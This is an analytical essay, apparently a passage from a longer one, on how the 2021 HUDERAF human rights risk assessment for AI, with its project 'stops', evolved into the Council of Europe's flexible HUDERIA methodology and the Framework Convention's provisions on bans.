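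But the argument fails for likelihood. HUDERAF defines "likely" to mean that the harm will probably occur, which suggests a chance of more than 50%. "Very likely" can't be ten times that, or even twice, because no probability exceeds 100%, so the top two levels are much closer together than a logarithmic scale requires.

Krisper proposes replacing such scales with risk estimates that use real quantities and probability distributions. HUDERAF rules this out because it rejects cost-benefit analysis for human rights. That is a fair reason not to put a price on dignity, but it does not justify adding the labels together. A table could instead assign a risk level to each combination of answers without any arithmetic, and people could argue about each entry on its merits.

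Mantelero makes more specific criticisms of HUDERAF's 2021 design, which adapted its likelihood and remediability tables from his earlier work with Samantha Esposito. One is that the formula gives extra weight to severity (gravity plus the number of people affected) without explanation. This is partly unfair, because HUDERAF does give a reason for the extra weight, which is that the UN human rights office treats severity as the predominant factor in human rights risk. But it doesn't explain why the extra weight is this large.

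Mantelero also objects to tying gravity to how long a harm lasts, since a short-lived harm can be grave, and to the fixed ranges for the number of people affected. In the article's example, a system that harmed all 5,000 patients with a rare disease would still get the lowest score for people affected. Another complaint is that the published grid of scores leaves out a severity of 2, the value for a minor harm to between 10,001 and 100,000 people. This omission matters little because a team can still work out the score from the formula.

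### Criticism of self-assessment

The objections to self-assessment apply to the stops as well as the score. Mantelero warns that checklists have limited value without experts to apply them. A test of the PCRA's successor, the Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), supports this. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a working group used AI to draft sample COBRA answers for a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes. The answers were systematic and well organised, but the group concluded that a balanced assessment required "considerable additional human input". A team in a hurry could easily submit such a draft unedited.

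While CAHAI was developing its impact assessment, two civil society organisations, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), raised a broader concern. Their *Recommendations for Incorporating Human Rights into AI Impact Assessments* warned that no standardised process for such assessments "can be considered truly accountable". According to ECNL's summary of the recommendations, the two organisations favoured assessments driven by affected communities.

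For projects with high or very high scores, HUDERAF recommends working with affected people as partners or giving them control over decisions. It also warns against consultation that serves only as public relations. But the project team chooses the form of engagement, within its budget and timetable, and completes the PCRA before that engagement begins.

HUDERAF defends the PCRA mainly by saying that its results are provisional. The score only helps a team decide how much effort to put into managing risks and involving stakeholders, who can then correct it. This is a good answer to complaints about crude scores, because during the impact assessment the team goes through the twenty harms again with the people affected and reconsiders how grave and widespread each would be.

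Stakeholder engagement is a weaker safeguard for the stops. It is meant to keep the whole PCRA accurate, and a team can revise its answers at any time. But the engagement steps focus on the Project Summary Report and the engagement plan, and the impact assessment's severity questions revisit only two questions from Section 1, on how many people are affected and how long the effects last. If a police force has wrongly marked the consent question "not applicable", the people it watches can object to the harm, but no step requires the force to reopen its answer.

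## What became of the stops in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA?

The guidance that the Council of Europe eventually adopted, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), contains none of the stops. It has no prohibitive, major or moderate risk factors, and no message telling a team to halt. (HUDERIA here means the whole guidance. In 2021 it was the name of the impact assessment stage.) Some of the concerns behind the stops remain as prompts for discussion. A team can still conclude that it should not build its system, but no particular answer requires that conclusion.

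### How the stops disappeared

CAHAI finished its work in December 2021, about three months after the Turing Institute submitted HUDERAF. Its final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), recommended a binding treaty and a non-binding model for impact assessment. The treaty would allow a ban or moratorium on any AI application that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

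CAHAI wanted to allow such a ban only if an unacceptable risk had been identified on an objective basis and careful examination had shown that no other feasible measure could reduce it equally well. There would also be a procedure for lifting a ban once the risk had fallen far enough. CAHAI said that particular attention might be needed for biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance, and for social scoring that determines access to essential services. It left room for exceptions even for these systems.

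The paper also mentions "prohibitive measures" in its chapter on impact assessment, but only as a last resort when mitigation is insufficient. Under the PCRA, by contrast, the project stopped first, and the team then had to find the missing safeguard.

Two of the design stops reappear in CAHAI's paper as proposed legal rights. People would have the right to know that they are interacting with an AI system and to choose a human "in addition to or instead of" the system. National law could make exceptions that were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Such exceptions would have solved a problem with questions 51 and 52 of the PCRA, which make none for the police or the tax office.

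CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took up the method in 2022. In May its Secretariat prepared the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), which renamed the PCRA as COBRA. COBRA was to be a threshold test, with specific questions based partly on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Systems unlikely to pose significant risks would need no further assessment, and all others would go on to stakeholder engagement and a full impact assessment. The test could therefore lead to more assessment but, unlike the PCRA, not to a stop.

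A confidential draft by the Council of Europe Secretariat, published by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, shows the next stage. It is undated but more developed than the outline. It keeps the distinction between circumstantial and modifiable risk factors and makes its purpose clearer. Modifiable factors should lead a team to change its practices to avoid the harm, and circumstantial ones should lead to mitigation. But the draft has no prohibitive category. The need to establish a legal basis and the possibility that someone could put the system to a prohibited use are now entries on a long list of risk factors, and neither is given more weight than biased data labelling, which is on the same list.

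The Secretariat's draft of HUDERIA already lacked the stops. When the Secretariat wrote it, the plan was still to annex the methodology to the treaty, and parts of the draft were phrased as requirements. This suggests that the stops were not dropped because HUDERIA became voluntary.

The Secretariat's reasons for wanting a flexible method probably explain more of what happened to the stops. In both the outline and the draft, it assumed that national authorities are better placed to make regulatory choices and should have a "margin of appreciation", the human rights term for a state's room to decide how to meet its obligations. It also wanted the method to fit the compliance practices that companies already followed. Neither text connects these reasons to the stops, so this is an inference. But deciding which systems nobody should build is a regulatory choice, and with a fixed list of stops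 the Council of Europe would have made that choice for every country.

### Triage and the "zero questions"

The CAI adopted the first part of HUDERIA on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four elements: COBRA, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. HUDERAF's assurance case is not among them. Organisations may change the order of the elements or use only some of them.

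COBRA itself has four steps. A team researches the background, analyses the risk factors, maps the possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and then carries out a triage. The risk factors fall into three groups:

- **Application context:** the sector, the law, the system's purpose, and any history of discrimination.
- **Design and development context:** the data, the model and their known limitations.
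- **Deployment context:** how people will use the system in practice, including staff training, data protection and precautions against misuse.

These groups replace both of HUDERAF's classifications. They help a team find risk factors at each stage of a project, but they do not show how serious a factor is or how much control the team has over it.

The team now judges the seriousness of each possible harm by four variables. *Scale* is how grave the harm would be. *Scope* covers how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are and how long the effects would last. *Reversibility* is how far those people could return to their earlier situation, and *probability* is how likely the harm is. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity.

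This improves on the risk index number in two ways. Reversibility counts from the start, whereas in HUDERAF it didn't count until the impact assessment. And in the later assessment, the team considers the proportion of a group that the system would harm, as well as the number of people. That answers Mantelero's objection about the 5,000 patients with a rare disease, since a system that harmed all of them would have the highest possible level of exposure.

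The Methodology does not prescribe a way of combining the variables, so a team or a national authority may use a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or a qualitative judgement. They no longer have to add up ordinal labels, but the Methodology also sets no level of risk that requires a particular response.

The team decides during the triage whether to proceed with a system. It can decide against the system either because the risks outweigh the benefits or because using it is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the team abandons the system as incompatible, it can skip the rest of HUDERIA.

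This comes closest to replacing the stops, but it leaves the team to decide whether to continue. The Methodology has no list of incompatible uses, and no answer or combination of answers determines the outcome. A welfare agency whose system suspends payments automatically, with no human control and no opt-out, would have triggered two stops in 2021. Under HUDERIA, it could record the same facts, judge that the savings justify the risks, and continue.

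To help with the comparison of risks and benefits, the Council of Europe provides a set of "zero questions". Despite the name, they come at the end of COBRA, once the team knows the risk factors and possible harms. They cover:

- whether AI suits the problem, and whether existing tools or processes would solve it better
- whether the system would meet the needs of the organisation using it
- whether its effects would be fair across the groups affected
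- whether good enough data is available
- whether the organisation has the staff and resources to manage the risks
- how people might misuse the system

In 2021, CAHAI suggested that public bodies should check whether AI was a good fit for their problem. HUDERIA extends this check to private companies. It can catch projects that the stops would have let through. Suppose the welfare agency gives its system every safeguard on the 2021 form, but most errors in benefit claims come from one confusing page of the application. The PCRA's stops would not apply, but the zero questions should lead the agency to rewrite the page instead.

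The triage would also catch the medical dosing system from the previous section, which reached the maximum risk score without triggering a stop. A team that thought catastrophic harm very likely could hardly claim that the benefits outweighed the risks.

However, counting benefits at all is a considerable change, because HUDERAF's test for stopping left them out. CAHAI's *Possible elements* also said that the impact assessment was not designed to balance good effects against bad ones. A legitimate interest could justify interfering with rights only at a later stage, and only if the interference was lawful, proportionate and necessary. HUDERIA does the balancing earlier, in its first element, and includes social benefits beyond the system's main purpose.

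One danger is that the people who want to build the system will estimate both its benefits and its risks. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people, as when an agency saves money and a few claimants wrongly lose their income. The incompatibility ground could protect those claimants, because it does not depend on how large the benefits are. But a team has to apply it separately, and the zero questions are mostly about weighing benefits against risks.

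### Stopping later on

HUDERIA comes closer than HUDERAF to having a second stop. In the mitigation plan, a team has "an opportunity to revisit the zero questions" using everything it has learned, including from any affected people it consulted. It can also discuss whether the system is in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Organisations should review their assessments throughout a system's life, so the same opportunity arises for systems already in use.

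The rest of the mitigation plan assumes that the system will continue. It keeps HUDERAF's order of preference, which starts with avoiding harm by changing the system or the processes behind it. The plan does not mention abandoning the system and has no procedure for suspending one that is already harming people. It mentions retirement only as the point at which the reviews end.

Someone who discovers a serious problem in a working system needs to know whether to switch it off while colleagues investigate. HUDERIA gives no advice about that, even if one could argue that a pause is a thorough change to how an organisation deploys a system.

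### What happened to each stop

The CAI adopted the second part of HUDERIA, the Model, on 5 November 2025. The Committee of Ministers approved it on 25 February 2026, and the Council of Europe published both parts together in April. The Model so far consists of resources for COBRA. Resources A, B and C cover the three groups of risk factors and contain 34 entries in all. Each entry has one or more questions, most of them open-ended, and an explanation of the possible risks, but no boxes to tick or prewritten messages.

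| Stop in 2021 | Closest match in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis (question 3) | A.2.1, on obligations in heavily regulated sectors; C.1.1, on personal data | Only partial prompts remain |
| On the EU's prohibited list (question 7) | None | Gone |
| No human control (question 50) | B.6.6, on human oversight; C.4.1, on training; C.5.1, on automation | Softened to prompts, but more detailed |
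| No opt-out (question 51) | None | Gone |
| No notice or consent (question 52) | B.5.2, on consent or another basis for using personal data | Gone, except for data |
| No information about profiling (question 59) | C.1.2, on profiling and behavioural steering | Softened to a prompt, content mostly kept |

The loss of question 3 is the most surprising. Entry A.2.1 descends from question 4, on regulated sectors, which was only a moderate risk factor. It helps a team identify the rules that apply to its system, but not establish whether the project is lawful. Entry C.1.1 covers unlawful use of personal data, which would catch many unlawful projects but not all. The Secretariat's confidential draft still included the legal basis, so someone later removed it or let it drop. Perhaps the drafters thought it too obvious to need an entry, since the law applies whether or not a team does the assessment.

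The removal of **question 7** is easier to understand. The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, is open to countries outside Europe, and the Model cites the American Convention on Human Rights alongside European treaties. An EU list would make little sense as a general test there. Entry B.6.7 covers repurposing, such as when someone uses a face recognition system for checking identity to find petty criminals at a concert. But this entry corresponds to the old question 8, and it refers to legal and regulatory "concerns" without mentioning prohibited uses.

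**Question 50** is no longer a stop in the HUDERIA, but its subject is covered in more detail. Unlike the 2021 question, entry B.6.6 lists features that could make control effective, such as the ability to override the system, limits that keep it within its intended scope, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Entry C.5.1 warns of "illusory" oversight, where a person nominally supervises the system but in practice relies on its output. A project in which one official approves hundreds of suspensions a day could have passed question 50. A team that took the new prompts seriously would notice the problem, but would not have to fix it.

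Of the design stops, **Questions 51 and 52** were preserved least. Resources A to C do not address whether a person can refuse to deal with an AI system and turn to a human. B.6.6 includes human review, which lets a claimant contest a decision but not avoid the chatbot. B.5.2 covers consent in relation to personal data, but accepts another legitimate basis in its place. That alternative makes the entry workable for the police, but there is no longer a separate entry for people who talk to a machine without knowing it.

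Question 59 is almost unchanged in the HUDERIA, where C.1.2 lists the same four items that people should be able to find out about. The question suits the new format well, because a news app that fails to explain its recommendations no longer has to stop.

The remaining resources help teams map possible harms. Resource E describes 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and Resource F matches them to sectors such as policing and healthcare.

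There is no Resource D. According to a footnote, the CAI considered including one and left open whether to add it later, but there is no description of what it would have contained. The letter was already missing from the 2024 Methodology, which refers to A, B, C, E and F. Since D would fall between the lists of risk factors and the areas of concern, it might have been another list of factors or a way of rating them, but this is a guess, and nothing links it to the stops.

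### Bans under the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe kept the idea of banning some uses of AI but put the decision in the treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds only the states that ratify it. Under Article 16, each of these states must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another appropriate measure for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

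This is weaker than a list of prohibited uses, because a state could assess the need for a ban and decide there is none. It is also looser than CAHAI's proposal, which called for an objective basis and a check that no other measure would work. Unlike HUDERAF's stops, however, a government ban is enforceable against a company that disagrees with it.

The test in Article 16 closely resembles the second ground in HUDERIA's triage, but a state applies the Article 16 test for everyone in its territory, while a project team applies HUDERIA's to its own system. Even if a state has not banned a use, a team that thinks it incompatible with human rights can decline to go ahead, although a competitor may then build the same system.

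The treaty also includes parts of the design stops. According to the Council of Europe's online handbook chapter *The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, states should seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people are notified when they interact with an AI system. When a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the safeguards should include human oversight, such as review by a person before or after the decision. These provisions correspond to the notice half of question 52 and to much of question 50. The handbook does not list the right to choose a human, which CAHAI had proposed, among the main requirements.

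The handbook's main text describes HUDERIA as guidance on how to "operationalise and implement" the treaty's obligations on risk assessment, but a footnote adds that HUDERIA is "not a means to implement" the treaty. The footnote is more carefully worded, and it matches the preface to the Model. A state has to meet the treaty's baseline for managing risks, but it can do so using all or part of HUDERIA, or another method.

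### Is the flexible form better?

The case for flexibility is partly practical. In its online overview of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe explains that contexts, needs and capacities differ, so users should have discretion over how to meet the goals. A small charity with a chatbot does not need the same procedure as a national migration agency. HUDERIA is also meant to work alongside other frameworks, including the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the rights assessment under the EU AI Act. A stop that conflicted with one of these frameworks would make HUDERIA harder to combine with it.

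The overly broad stops in HUDERAF strengthen this case, because prompts let a team allow for an emergency ward or a police investigation.

The best counterarguments come from the Council of Europe's earlier papers. CAHAI wanted the criteria for classifying risk to be "concrete, clear, and with an objective basis", to give people legal certainty. In its 2022 outline, the Council of Europe Secretariat promised "a uniform approach" to identifying and assessing risks. The final version provides neither such criteria nor a uniform approach. Two welfare agencies could put identical systems through COBRA, weigh the benefits differently, and reach opposite decisions while both following the guidance.

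The Model's preface weakens it further by stating that its resources are meant to "inspire customised approaches", not to serve as examples of best practice or set minimum standards. A claimant who complained that an agency offered no human alternative would get little help from HUDERIA, whereas under HUDERAF she could at least have pointed to a stop the agency had ignored.

Flexibility also requires more of the people doing the assessment, as the trial of COBRA on a diabetes prediction tool suggested. The stops would have given even a careless team a clear warning if it answered truthfully, whereas with COBRA such a team might write several pages of sensible text about risks without ever seriously considering abandoning the project.

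A government that wants firmer rules could restore some of the stops. The Council of Europe expects that others may turn the COBRA resources into online tools. Such a tool could attach a stop to B.6.6 for a system with no human oversight, and the government could require public bodies to use it.

It would also have to settle who can overrule a stop. The Model is due to include a section on roles and responsibilities, along with materials on stakeholder engagement. The original plan was to adopt the engagement materials in 2025, but when the Council of Europe published the Model in April 2026, another of its committees, the CDNET, was still due to produce both later that year. Until a team assigns those roles, it may have no specific person responsible for deciding not to proceed.
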